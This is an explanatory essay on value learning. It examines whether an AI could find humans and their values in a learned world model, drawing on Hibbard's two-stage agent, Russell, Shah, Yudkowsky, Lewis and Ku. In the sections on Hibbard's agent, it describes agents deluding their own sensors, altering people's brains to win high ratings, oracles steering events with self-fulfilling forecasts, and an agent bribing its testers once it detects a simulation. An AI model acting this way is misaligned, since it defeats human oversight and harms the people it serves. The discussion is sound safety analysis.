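# Whether an AI can learn human values from a complete model of the world before "human" is defined

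## What a value learner needs to know about humans

Value learning is the project of having an AI system infer what people value from evidence, such as what they do and say, instead of giving it a finished list of goals. The system then acts on what it has inferred. Either its designers or the system itself must therefore settle which things in the world are humans. One proposal, the world-model-first approach, postpones that step. The AI first builds a complete model of reality without a definition of "human", and only afterwards looks for people and their values inside the model. Whether this could work is as much a philosophical question as an engineering one, because it depends on what a human is and on whether the facts about people determine what they value.

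Most practical work on value learning avoids the problem of defining "human" because the experimenter decides beforehand whose behaviour goes into the data, so the algorithm never has to identify the human. Inverse reinforcement learning, a standard technique, takes a record of behaviour and searches for goals that would make the behaviour sensible. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to several values at once, each with its own component in the reward. One of its test problems is choosing routes on a network inspired by Shanghai's roads, where the values correlate and are hard to separate. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) suggests that people hold many of their values because those values serve more basic ones, so an AI that represents these links can predict values it has had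 no chance to observe from those it has observed.

### A robot, an empty fridge and a cat

Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)* reports an example from a talk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A domestic robot is looking after some hungry children. The fridge is empty, and the robot sees the family cat. If it considers the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value, it cooks the cat.

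To plan dinner, the robot needs a world model, an internal account of its environment that it uses to predict what will happen. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard writes such a model as a probability distribution. Let *h* be the history of the robot's actions and observations so far, *a* its next action and *o* what it observes afterwards. The model gives ρ(*o* | *ha*), the probability of observing *o* if the robot does *a* after *h*. For example, this might be the probability that the robot will see the children fed within the hour if it orders groceries.

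The robot also needs a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that are preferable. Hibbard's agent combines the two in a pair of equations:

v(*ha*) = Σₒ ρ(*o* | *ha*) · v(*hao*)

v(*h*) = u(*h*) + γ · maxₐ v(*ha*)

The first line multiplies the value of each observation that might follow an action by that observation's probability and adds up the results. The second adds the utility of the present situation, u(*h*), to γ times the value of the best next action, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces this value because it lies in the future. The agent then takes the action with the highest value.

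Suppose that cooking the cat would feed the children within the hour with probability 0.95, and ordering groceries would do so with probability 0.80. If the robot's utility function counts only food (1 for fed, 0 for hungry), cooking the cat scores 0.95 and ordering groceries scores 0.80, so the robot cooks the cat. With the same predictions, a different utility function might assign 1 to fed children and a live cat, 0.7 to hungry children and a live cat, and 0 to any outcome in which the cat is dead. Ordering groceries then scores 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.7 = 0.94 and cooking the cat scores 0, so the robot orders groceries. The same world model can therefore lead to either choice, depending on the utility function. Better predictions would only help the first robot feed the children more reliably, and would not make it value the cat.

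A value learner also needs to know the human ontology. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a mind or model uses to describe the world. The family's ontology contains pets, while the robot's might contain warm objects of about four kilograms, or items that no person could name, and the robot could still predict the cat's movements very well. Hibbard points out that an agent has no direct access to its environment. Its utility function can refer only to what is in its model, so designers must express their intentions in the model's terms. In his example of a model error, an agent mistakes a pistol on a table for a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head trying to dry its hair. A more awkward case would be a model that predicts everything correctly but has no single item that corresponds to "pet" or "human", because an instruction not to harm humans could not then refer to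 anything in the model.

Engineers have mostly avoided this problem by building the ontology themselves. When Hibbard wrote, people had designed most of the environment model in Google's self-driving car, including its representation of pedestrians. He expected later systems to learn models too complex for any human to follow, and no designer will have specified pedestrians in those.

### What "ambitious" value learning asks for

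Russell's robot only has to run a household, but some alignment researchers have asked for much more. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah (2018) looks for a definition of the behaviour that people would want from an AI. He separates this from the problem of computing that behaviour, and he allows hopelessly impractical schemes. The designer may assume infinite computing power and ask a human any number of questions. The data may include what a person would do in any simulated environment, complete with false memories of the life that led there. This is more ambitious than imitation because a system that copies people can at best match them, whereas Shah wants a system that learns what humans care about, as an explicit utility function, and pursues it more capably than they could.

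These assumptions remove the risk that the AI will act before its estimate has settled, or that the estimate will fail in unfamiliar conditions. They don't identify the human, though. With unlimited computing power, the AI can answer any well-posed question about the data, but "what does the human want?" is not well posed until something has picked out the human.

A commenter under Shah's post came close to this complaint. Swapping a written list of values for a pointer to human data looks like a great simplification, the commenter argued, but "Pointing at what the “human” is is hard", people contradict themselves, and many different goals fit the same actions. Shah replied that his next four posts would make just these points, apart from the one about pointing at the human and the one about how to interpret a brain. So even a sequence of posts on the idealised problem left the matter of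 finding the human to one side. (Shah was no advocate of the ambitious version. He thought it difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for.)

Another reader objected that someone with different life experiences becomes a different person with different values, so it is unclear whose utility function the thought experiment's simulated lives would reveal. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are today, with real memories intact, and adding new experiences only from that point on. He conceded that anyone who thinks different experiences make a different person has good reason to regard the search for a true human utility function as doomed.

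### Two orders of work

Designers could take either of two approaches. In the world-model-first approach, the AI learns to predict its environment, including people, before anyone tells it whose values matter. It then finds the humans in its model and works out what they value. In the definition-first approach, the designers start by defining "human", and perhaps also "value", and the AI then studies the beings that fit the definition.

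Modelling the world first is attractive because people are bad at describing themselves. Hibbard cites experiments in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Many of the men then explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. If people can be this wrong about a choice they have just made, there is little reason to trust a definition of human values written by programmers. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) argues that people already trust a computer's calculations over their own, and that if they knew an AI was better than they are at inferring values from behaviour, they should likewise trust its inferences over anything they could program in advance. According to the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues more generally that a superintelligence's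 beliefs are more likely to be true than human beliefs, so humanity should defer to it wherever feasible.

The comparison with arithmetic is limited because everybody agrees on what makes a sum correct before the calculator starts, and nobody has shown that there is an equally settled standard for which things are humans and what they value. Deference on matters of fact doesn't settle that standard. *The AI is the model* asks whether an AI with a complete understanding of humans could turn it into a utility function over whole histories of the world, and answers "maybe". Its minimum requirement is lower: an AI that can predict which actions will do a good job of satisfying human values, whether or not it can print those values out. Even this requirement mentions human values, so something must still connect the phrase to the model.

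The definition-first approach starts from that missing connection. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* holds that value learners need, at the least, a definition of "human values". Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, complains that none of the proposals he reviews supplies a satisfactory definition, and he does not think observed choices can replace one. His best example is a test called "Less Is More". A child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other, so to get five treats the child must point at the tray with two. Three-year-olds often point at the five, even though they understand the rule. A learner that equated values with choices would conclude that these children prefer fewer treats. More data of the same kind would not correct this error, because the learner is wrong about what a value is.

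Another reason to define "human" first is safety. The definition sets the target before a powerful system acts, while people can still debate and change it. If the AI models the world first, a very capable system exists for some time with no target or only a provisional one. Hibbard calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because learning human values takes powerful AI, but powerful AI is ethical only if it already has those values. He proposes a two-stage agent that models the world without acting in it and only then consults the people in the model. A drawback of defining "human" first is that the people who write the definition know less than the system that will use it, and as Shah notes, even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results.

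### Whose values, and whose interests

Northeastern University also lists Russell's three principles for future AI. The machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it should begin uncertain about what they are, and it should learn them by studying human behaviour. He would like a robot that notices the empty fridge and the cat and phones the mother to ask. He also imagines a robot that abandons the family to help impoverished people in Sudan. The buyers presumably meant "human" to cover only themselves, but that robot has taken it to mean everyone.

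The example of the mother and the cat shows that the word "human" conflates two questions, whose values the AI learns and whose interests matter morally. The beings whose values it learns form the extrapolation base. Those whose interests matter morally are moral patients, whether or not anyone consults their values. The mother belongs to both groups. Nobody proposes to consult the cat about dinner, but most people would say that cooking the cat would harm it.

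The two classes also affect each other. A robot that learns only the family's values will spare the cat if the family loves it, without having to determine whether cats matter in their own right. If the family doesn't care, the cat is safe only if the designers have provided for its interests separately.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, drew the distinction in a comment under his 2008 post *Nonperson Predicates*, which warns that an AI's models of people might be so detailed as to be people themselves. One commenter could not see how an AI could count as friendly to people unless it could already tell people from non-people. Yudkowsky answered in terms of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), his proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. He wrote that such an AI could have one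 definition for "sentient being" and another for "the class I am to extrapolate". In theory, the designers could give it the class to extrapolate by pointing, without much concern for borderline cases, and let it work out which beings are sentient. But they would have to be sure that it could reach the right answer without creating sentient beings along the way.

Pointing looks feasible because few intermediate cases exist at present. Yudkowsky remarked that this can make the line between existing people and existing non-people sharper than the line between the ideal categories. His short, partly joking list of exceptions was chimpanzees, cryonics patients, Terri Schiavo (an American woman in a vegetative state whose case went through the courts for years), and babies aged exactly one year, two months and five days. Someone replied that designers could in theory point to every person and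 build the AI never to extend the class, but was not sure about endorsing such a design because it left open who ought to be in the class.

A second weakness is that the sharp line depends on what exists when someone points to humans, and that changes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes CEV as running on "currently existing humans", so the set of people it includes depends on the date.

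### Eight test cases

Yudkowsky's exceptions, and some beings that have appeared since or may appear later, are a fair test of any proposal about the word "human". For each being, the proposal should determine whether the AI learns that being's values and whether that being's interests count.

- **A newborn.** It wants milk and warmth, but it has no opinions about the future and nobody can question it.
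- **An adult with severe dementia**, whose wishes today may contradict the ones they held for sixty years.
- **An embryo.** It has human DNA and, in its first weeks, no brain from which anyone could read a value.
- **A cryonics patient**, someone whose body or brain others have preserved at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope of revival. There may be plenty of evidence about what this person valued, and there is no current behaviour at all.
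- **An emulation**, a computer program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. The behaviour is there and the biology is missing.
- **A chimpanzee.** It makes choices that an algorithm could learn from, much as it could from a toddler's.
- **A language model.** It has learned from an enormous quantity of human writing and can state preferences fluently, for reasons that may have little in common with a person's.
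- **A person born in 2150.** No one can point at them, no data about them exist, and what the AI does in the meantime will help to determine who they are.

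## Hibbard's two-stage agent, which models the world and then questions the people in it

Hibbard sets out the world-model-first approach in equations, which show exactly where the word "human" comes in. He starts with a general problem, which is that a designer wants to give an agent a goal about something in its world model before the agent has built that model. His solution is a model-based utility function, which refers to items in the model the agent learns instead of to its raw observations. The designer describes in advance what the goal is about, and once the agent has learned its model, it finds the item that fits the description.

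### A description that finds its target

Hibbard's example is an environment with three Boolean (true-or-false) variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. The variable *s* becomes true if exactly one of *r* and *v* was true on the previous step, and false otherwise, except that one time in a hundred the result is reversed. The agent's two sensors show *s* and *v*, but not *r*. After a long training period, the agent starts to earn 1 point whenever its guess of "true" or "false" matches the variable that its sensors do not show.

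Apart from the random reversals, the variables normally go through this cycle:

| Step | *s* (seen) | *r* (not seen) | *v* (seen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | false |
| 3 | true | false | true |
| 4 | true | true | false |
| 5 | true | true | true |
| 6 | false | true | true |
| 7 | false | false | true |

The sensors show the same thing at steps 1 and 4, with *s* true and *v* false, but both are false at step 2 and both are true at step 5. The agent therefore cannot explain its readings with *s* and *v* alone. Two Boolean variables have only four combinations, too few to keep track of a cycle of seven, while three variables have eight. Hibbard's agent prefers short explanations, and Hibbard used a small program to check that no other rules of the same length would produce this cycle. With enough training, the agent almost certainly arrives at a model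 with three environment variables. Two of them appear on its sensors, so the description fits only the third.

The agent can also overwrite its sensors with any readings it chooses. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who had studied such agents mathematically, called this kind of device a delusion box and argued that an agent whose reward arrives through its observations would use it to make those observations perfect. Hibbard proves that his agent would not, because its points depend on *r* and it needs genuine readings to work out *r*. He calculates that it guesses correctly 99% of the time with working sensors and 50% of the time with overwritten ones.

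This protection has limits. In a world without randomness, an agent that had learned the rules could predict *r* forever without looking, so it would have no reason to keep its sensors working. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that a utility function that refers to the state of the world can still reward self-delusion if that state includes the corrupted signal. Hibbard replied privately that his functions differ in spirit from those the paper analyses, though the paper finds that a similar argument against self-delusion seems to apply to both.

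The description "the variable not observed" picks out the right variable because Hibbard knew what the finished model would look like. If the model had no unobserved variable, or had two, the description would fail, and according to *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the agent would either fail or keep searching for something that fits. Hibbard acknowledges that the description amounts to an assumption about the environment. He also assumes that the agent builds its models out of Boolean variables. A model consisting of a single counter with eight settings could predict the same readings equally well, but it would have no separate variable that matches the description.

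His more realistic example is a utility function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent would have to recognise John Smith and health in whatever model it had learned. Hibbard expects that designers will know enough about the world to write descriptions flexible enough for this. But "not observed" is an unusually easy description, because the agent can check it against its own sensors without knowing anything else about the world, and nobody has a test like that for "human". When Hibbard turns to human values, he doesn't ask the agent to find the humans by description.

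### The first agent learns and does not act

The design has two agents because of the chicken-and-egg problem, and the first of them only builds a model. Hibbard's equation 7.1 describes everything it does:

λ(*h*ₘ) := argmax over *q* of P(*h*ₘ | *q*) · φ(*q*)

Here *h*ₘ is the record of actions and observations up to time *m*, and each *q* is a computer program that might be generating the observations. P(*h*ₘ | *q*) is the probability that the program would have produced the record, and φ(*q*) is a prior probability, higher for shorter programs. The agent picks the program with the largest product P(*h*ₘ | *q*)φ(*q*).

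Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, the 2012 paper that first proposed the design, has a small example of the first factor. If a program produces the observation 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, it produces the record 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The prior in that paper divides a program's score by four for every additional bit of length, so a longer program scores higher only if it makes the record more than four times as probable for each bit it adds. The search is finite because a program that lists the whole record produces it with certainty, and no longer program can score higher. A finite search can still be infeasible, and Hibbard says that his equations need approximations in practice.

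Hibbard does not expect the model to be literally complete. He considers convergence on the true model purely theoretical because the universe has so many possible states. The designers choose how long a record and how much computing power to give the first agent, and they start the second agent when they judge the model accurate enough.

The model has to learn from a record that contains actions in order to predict what actions lead to, but the first agent isn't allowed to act. Hibbard has many separate surrogate agents act in its place. Each surrogate communicates with a single person, in ordinary language and pictures, and not with other surrogates, so none of them can build a model of society. The first agent watches these conversations and how people interact with each other and with physical objects.

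The surrogates also solve the problem of locating a particular person in the model, which did not arise in Hibbard's toy world. Each conversation gives the model a labelled channel to one person. Once the agent has learned how Maria replies to questions sent along her channel, it can put new questions to the modelled Maria in the same way. Nobody has to find Maria among the model's internal variables or discover which of them are her values. Hibbard says that people do not know how to understand human behaviour by inspecting such a model. This is probably the best feature of the design, because it works even if the model's ontology is completely unlike ours.

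### The second agent asks the modelled people for ratings

The second agent does act, and it gets its utility function by questioning the people in the finished model. Take some possible course of events in the model, *z*′. The agent asks the modelled person *d* to rate what they have just lived through on a scale from 0 to 1. The model is probabilistic, so it yields a range of possible answers, and equation 7.7 averages them:

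rating by *d* = Σ P(*z*″ | *z*′) · *w*(*z*″) / Σ P(*z*″ | *z*′)

Each *z*″ is a continuation in which *d* answers within a reasonable time, and *w*(*z*″) is the answer. Suppose the modelled Maria would answer 0.9 with probability 0.5 and 0.6 with probability 0.3, and would otherwise not answer in time. Her rating is (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) / 0.8, or about 0.79. Equation 7.8 then averages everyone's ratings. Hibbard compares this to one person, one vote, because each person's rating must be between 0 and 1.

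A modelled person can rate an enormous number of futures, including many that the real person would never have considered when writing down their values. Hibbard supports this with an analogy to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of actual language did better than programs that followed linguists' rules. He also compares his method with democracy, where voters must predict a policy's effects before deciding whether they want it. In his method, the AI predicts the effects and people only judge them.

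Equation 7.7 has a serious defect, though. It takes its ratings from people as they will be in the future, and the agent can influence what they will be like. It might find that the easiest way to get high ratings is to operate on people's brains so that they rate everything highly. (Hibbard's own proposal of 2001, to train AI on human expressions of happiness, had the same weakness.)

His remedy is to have present people rate the future. The agent runs two copies of the model, one at the future state and one at the present. It connects them so that today's Maria can explore the future in an interactive simulation, with images and sound, and then rate it. Equation 7.9 averages her possible answers, as equation 7.7 did. The agent cannot be certain of the exact present state, so equation 7.10 averages again over the present states that fit the record. Equation 7.11 averages over people, and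 equation 7.12 averages over the internal states of the model consistent with a given future history. Equation 7.13 sets the raters' date to *m*, the end of the first agent's record. The result is the utility function in the second agent's decision rule, which has the same form as the pair of equations for the robot and the cat.

The raters are fixed at time *m*, so operating on Maria next year cannot change the rating that today's Maria gives. But the agent may still alter people if today's people would give high ratings to a future in which they had changed, or if they failed to notice the change while exploring it. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, calls it an interesting question how current people would value futures in which their values are different. He also notes a similar idea in Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, in which people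 watch films of possible future lives and say which they prefer. Hibbard admits that both versions are limited because people judge a life without living it.

The last adjustment concerns people who do badly. An average can be high even though a few people are miserable, and Hibbard takes seriously the objection of the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the worst off. Hibbard considers using only the lowest rating (equation 7.14). He rejects this, partly because no society gives all its help to its least contented members and partly because one inconsolable person could make every future look equally bad. Instead, equation 7.15 puts each rating through a function *f* before averaging:

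utility = Σ *f*(rating by *d*) / |*D*|

The function always rises, but more slowly at higher ratings, so moving somebody from 0.1 to 0.2 adds more than moving them from 0.8 to 0.9. Hibbard later called this "a hack" and added that there seem to be no good theoretical answers about how to combine different people's utilities.

### Who is on the list

In that equation, *D* is the set of humans and |*D*| is the number of humans in it. In both the 2012 paper and the book, *D* starts as an explicit list that the designers compile. Even if the first agent produced an excellent model of biology, language and society, the second agent would still take its list of humans from the designers.

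Much can depend on this. Suppose, for example, the list has three people on it and the agent is choosing between two futures, A and B. The designers have left a fourth being off the list, though the model can predict its ratings as well as anyone else's.

| | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second person | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Third person | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Average of the three** | **0.60** | **0.57** |
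| Unlisted being | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| **Average of all four** | **0.45** | **0.65** |

The agent brings about A if the list has three names, and B if the designers add the fourth. The world model is the same in both cases, including its predictions of what all four would say. A better model would make the numbers in the table more accurate, but it could not determine how many rows the agent should average.

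The adjustment for the badly off can also change the outcome. Hibbard does not specify *f*, but one function that meets his conditions is *f*(*x*) = *x*(3 − *x*)/2. With this function, A scores 0.66 and B scores 0.69 across the three listed people, and B wins because the third person rated A low. However, no choice of *f* gives weight to a being outside the list, since *f* only adjusts ratings from people on it.

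An unlisted being can still benefit from the sympathy of listed ones. Suppose the first person learns how badly the fourth being would fare under A and lowers their rating of A from 0.9 to 0.7. The average for A falls to 0.53, and B wins without any change to the list. Hibbard calls his own design extremely intrusive, and some people might refuse to let the AI model them. Those who opt out completely would have no direct influence on what the AI does, and he writes that their only protection would be the compassion of the others.

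Hibbard also says that an AI serving private interests could restrict the list *D* to its owners, or weight their ratings by the number of shares they hold. In the extreme case, *D* contains one person. In *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he suggests that unequal weights might reward the people who develop AI systems. Whatever the list or weights, the first agent and the world model could be the same.

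The test cases suggest that the interview method does not help to decide who belongs on the list, even though only a being with values could give meaningful ratings. A language model will give a number between 0 and 1 if asked, and an emulation could too. A newborn cannot, and for minor children Hibbard would ask the modelled parents or guardians instead. That is reasonable for the newborn, but a zookeeper could answer for a chimpanzee in the same way, and prospective parents could answer for an embryo. Hibbard mentions children only as one example of people who are not competent to give ratings, so someone would also have to decide whether the adult with severe dementia answers in person. If the model classes a cryonics patient as dead, the patient's rating is 0 for every future, which has no effect on the agent's choice. The person born in 2150 is not on the first list, and Hibbard treats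 later changes to *D* as a separate problem.

The list is defensible because a designer who can name every living person doesn't need a definition of "human". The list would be uncontroversial for nearly everyone alive now, and specifying it takes far less than specifying everything those people value. Hibbard's design gets the values, which people are bad at writing down, from the model. But the design isn't a complete world-model-first approach, because the designer settles who counts as "human" by hand before the second agent asks its first question.

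### Whether the modelling agent is harmless

The approach also depends on the first stage being safe. Hibbard says the first agent cannot endanger humans, and he supports this with Proposition 7.1, which states that the agent will report its model accurately and take no unintended instrumental actions. These are actions, such as deceiving people or acquiring more computers, that an agent might take because they help with almost any goal.

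In the proof, the agent maximises only the score in equation 7.1, which depends on the record and the candidate program. The record ends before the agent reports anything, so no report can change the score, and the agent gains nothing by reporting an inaccurate model. The record may contain enough information to work out what people will do with the model, but the agent never makes that calculation because it lacks the equations for predicting the effects of its own actions.

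This is a good argument that the agent has no incentive to manipulate anyone, but it does not show that the report has no harmful effects. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) puts the objection in terms of oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Once somebody reads an oracle's answer and acts on it, the answer becomes one of the causes of the events it describes.

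*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a simple experiment in which an oracle forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies, and investors and customers react to the published forecasts. A company's actual profit is 70% of what it would have been without the forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 100 and the oracle publishes a forecast of 100, the company makes 70 + 60 = 130. The only forecast that comes true is 175, because 70 + 0.6 × 175 = 175. An oracle scored on the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore learn to forecast 175, which would raise the company's profit from 100 to 175.

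Hibbard's agent differs from this oracle because it explains a record that already exists and is not rewarded for later accuracy. This difference is less certain to hold if the process repeats. Hibbard wants the second agent to relearn the model periodically, perhaps at every step, and the later records will include people's reactions to what the AI did with earlier models. An agent that computed equation 7.1 exactly would still have no reason to influence those reactions, since each time it would only look for the best explanation of the past. But engineers would have to use an approximation. If they trained it over many rounds by comparing its forecasts with what happened after people had read them, they could restore the incentive that the proof rules out.

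Several researchers have proposed ways to keep that incentive out. The experiment with the companies used one of these, a counterfactual oracle, which learns only from occasions when nobody sees its answer. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains, such an oracle always gives the answer that would best predict the future if nobody read it. It would forecast 100 for the company above, which is wrong when people do read the forecast, because the company then makes 130.

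A more recent proposal, Scientist AI, combines a powerful predictor that has no goals of its own with separate safeguards. *AI Safety* (2026) describes its training as consequence-invariant, meaning the predictor's reward doesn't depend on what its predictions bring about after deployment. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses the worry that a good predictor would learn to influence the world. The predictor can forecast the effects of publishing a prediction, but those effects are never used to train it. When several predictions would each be self-fulfilling, a separate part of the system chooses between them using explicit criteria that people can audit.

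These replies strengthen Hibbard's claim about incentives, but the report would still have effects. Somebody has to decide which self-fulfilling prediction to publish, and that decision requires values. The most important user of the model in Hibbard's design is also the second agent, which acts on it in the real world. Hibbard says he cannot prove that this agent avoids all unintended behaviour. He argues that it would not cause human extinction, because every sane person would give that almost the lowest possible rating, and that it would also avoid anything a large majority abhorred. The argument is plausible if the modelled ratings are accurate, but it offers much less protection to a minority, and none directly to a being that is not on the list.

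Hibbard would therefore test the second agent before releasing it, using the first agent's model as a simulated world. Designers could examine the futures that a proposed agent steers towards and measure people's health or wealth in them. The simulation must finish before anyone looks at it. Otherwise the agent might work out that it was in a simulation and bribe the testers by promising to act for them in the real world if they changed the simulation in its favour.

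## Reading beliefs and values from a complete causal description of a brain

Hibbard's second agent asks the modelled people questions, so it never has to find their values inside its model. An AI might instead read people's values from a description of their brains. It would then depend less on what people say about futures they have only briefly explored, but it would need a rule that connects physical states with beliefs and desires. Philosophers were looking for such a rule long before anyone thought of giving one to an AI.

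### Lewis's problem about Karl

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including the mass and charge of every particle in him, his physical history and what he would do in situations that never arise. From these facts, the interpreter has to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean. Lewis used this thought experiment to ask how the physical facts about a person determine the mental ones, not to give practical advice. He took for granted that they do, as far as anything does, so two physically identical Karls could not want different things.

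The interpreter also needs principles, and Lewis lists six, which he takes from common sense. He thinks people share an unwritten theory of how beliefs, desires and actions normally fit together, and that having beliefs and desires just means having states that more or less conform to this theory.

Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what his body does. If his arm goes up, they should make raising it a good idea. Lewis would spell this out with decision theory. Karl's action should have at least as high an expected utility, according to his own beliefs and desires, as anything else he could do at that moment.

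This leaves too many possibilities open. Suppose Karl drinks from a glass of sea water. He may have wanted fresh water and believed the glass contained it, or he may have known it was sea water and wanted some. Drinking it would be reasonable in either case.

The Principle of Charity supports the account on which Karl made a mistake. In its crude form, the principle is that interpreters should credit Karl with their own beliefs and desires wherever the other principles allow. Lewis prefers a version that makes allowances for Karl's circumstances. A single method of learning from evidence should produce roughly our beliefs from our evidence and roughly Karl's beliefs from his. A single set of basic values should also produce roughly our desires from our beliefs and roughly Karl's desires from his. If nobody told Karl that the water came from the sea, we would probably have made the same mistake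 in his place. The word "roughly" leaves room for differences in upbringing, which in Lewis's example may have taught Karl to like raw eel.

The other four principles concern language. Truthfulness requires that Karl and the people he talks to have the attitudes that make up a convention of telling the truth. If one of his words means that a lion is present, for example, he should want to say it only when there is a lion. Generativity requires that the meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and reasonably simple set of rules. Manifestation requires that what he is ready to say reveal his beliefs, unless he has a reason to deceive. The Triangle Principle requires that his attitudes be the same whether the interpreter expresses them in Karl's language or in the interpreter's own. Lewis would apply Rationalization and Charity first, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour, and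 then work out the language. In this order, a being can have desires without having a language, so an interpreter could at least try the method on a chimpanzee.

Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, blames the 1974 paper for much of the confusion about Lewis's theory. The paper's use of decision theory can suggest that anyone with beliefs and desires must be perfectly rational. Lewis repeatedly said elsewhere that decision theory idealises people and that common sense expects only a modicum of rationality. The difference affects how we interpret the children in the "Less Is More" test, who point at five treats and so receive two. An interpreter who insists on perfect rationality has to say either that the children want two or that they misunderstood the rule. An interpreter who expects less can say that they want five and can't control the pointing.

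Charity has to start from somebody's values. Lewis admits that what Karl, the person being interpreted, ought to desire is only our opinion, and asks whether it would be better to go by an opinion we don't hold. This is a fair reply when one person interprets another, but an AI might have no human values to attribute to Karl, in which case its designers would have to supply them. For a value learner, charity is therefore a normative assumption, meaning an assumption, not supplied by the facts alone, about how behaviour or brain states relate to values.

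Lewis accepts that there may be no interpretation that fits all the principles perfectly, and that several compromises may be equally good, as perhaps with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. An AI that had to act on the thief's desires would then need a further rule for choosing between the compromises. However, Lewis refuses to believe that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and still disagree about what Karl wants. If someone proved that the known principles allowed this, he writes, that would show that some principles were still missing. He calls this a credo and gives no argument for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the opposing position, which it traces to W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, that there is never a single correct way to determine what someone means and believes.

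### Interpreting Karl as a human

Lewis later decided that he had been wrong to consider Karl in isolation. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. When a normal 58C is in a certain hardware state, it has the number 6099241494 in register 17. Suppose a defective 58C can enter this state, but the state no longer plays its usual role. Lewis says that this calculator still has the number in register 17, because that is what the state amounts to in 58Cs generally. Similarly, Karl may desire fame because he is in the state that amounts to a desire for fame in most members of his kind, even if it has unusual effects in him.

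This correction brings the word "human" into the interpretation. An interpreter who knows about every particle in Karl still has to decide which beings to compare him with, such as all humans or only people with his illness. Lewis concedes that the choice may be unclear, and that Karl's desires are indeterminate where different choices give conflicting results. He also allows that human brains may turn out to differ so much that Karl's kind contains only Karl and some of the people he might have been.

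For example, a woman with severe dementia might try to leave the house every morning at seven. Her brain may be in a state that in most people is a desire to go to work, but in her it no longer leads to the usual planning. She wants to go to work if the state is interpreted by its role in humans generally, but she may only be restless if it is interpreted by its role in her alone. According to Elliott, Lewis didn't expect common sense to have settled answers about unusual cases, since being prepared for them is "not worth the bother of solving countless problems in advance". This is reasonable for everyday life, but a powerful AI would have to decide how to treat the woman.

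### A program for finding values in a brain

June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) introduced MetaEthical.AI, a theory of this kind written as computer code. The program defines an ethical utility function for an AI. Ku assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world, including the physical workings of adult human brains. These assumptions let Ku work on the philosophical problems separately from the engineering. In practice, Ku expects a scaled-down AI to estimate people's values from ordinary data about them, but thinks it should have an accurate concept of what it is estimating.

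The models are causal in the sense developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Such a model consists of variables and rules for how each depends on others, so it can be used to calculate what would happen if someone changed one of them. For each brain, the program looks for a decision algorithm, which is a description in terms of degrees of belief and preferences instead of neurons. It also looks for a function that translates brain states into states of this algorithm. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), Ku's later outline, requires two routes from a brain state to a decision to give the same result. In simplified notation:

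*f*(*T*(*b*)) = *D*(*f*(*b*))

Here *b* is the brain's present state, *T* moves the brain forward according to its physical causes, *D* moves the decision algorithm forward according to its own rules, and *f* is the translation. Suppose a simple brain has two states that both translate as "expects rain and wants to stay dry". The translation works if physical causes lead from both to states that translate as "decides to take an umbrella". Running the brain and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then working out what a person with those attitudes would decide. The translation would fail if either starting state led to one that translates as "decides to leave the umbrella at home".

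Some useless translations would also pass this test, such as translating every brain state into the same decision state or merely giving each brain state a new name. Ku's other criteria exclude these. The algorithm should explain as much as possible, which a single decision state cannot do, and it should greatly compress the brain's causal rules, which renaming does not do. Its degrees of belief should also obey the laws of probability, and its decisions should serve its preferences.

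Ku summarises the method as choosing the most charitable interpretation, but the criteria in the outline are narrower than Lewis's principle. They favour interpretations on which Karl is consistent and pursues his aims sensibly, without requiring his aims to resemble anyone else's. The designers therefore don't have to write down any human values at the start, but the criteria may allow some odd interpretations. For example, a person who takes an umbrella might be interpreted as expecting sunshine and wanting to carry the umbrella for show.

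The program can reject many of these by checking how the brain would respond to every possible input. If a forecast of sunshine would make Karl leave the umbrella at home, he doesn't carry it for show. Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour provably leaves many sets of values possible, but Ku's program also uses the causes inside the brain.

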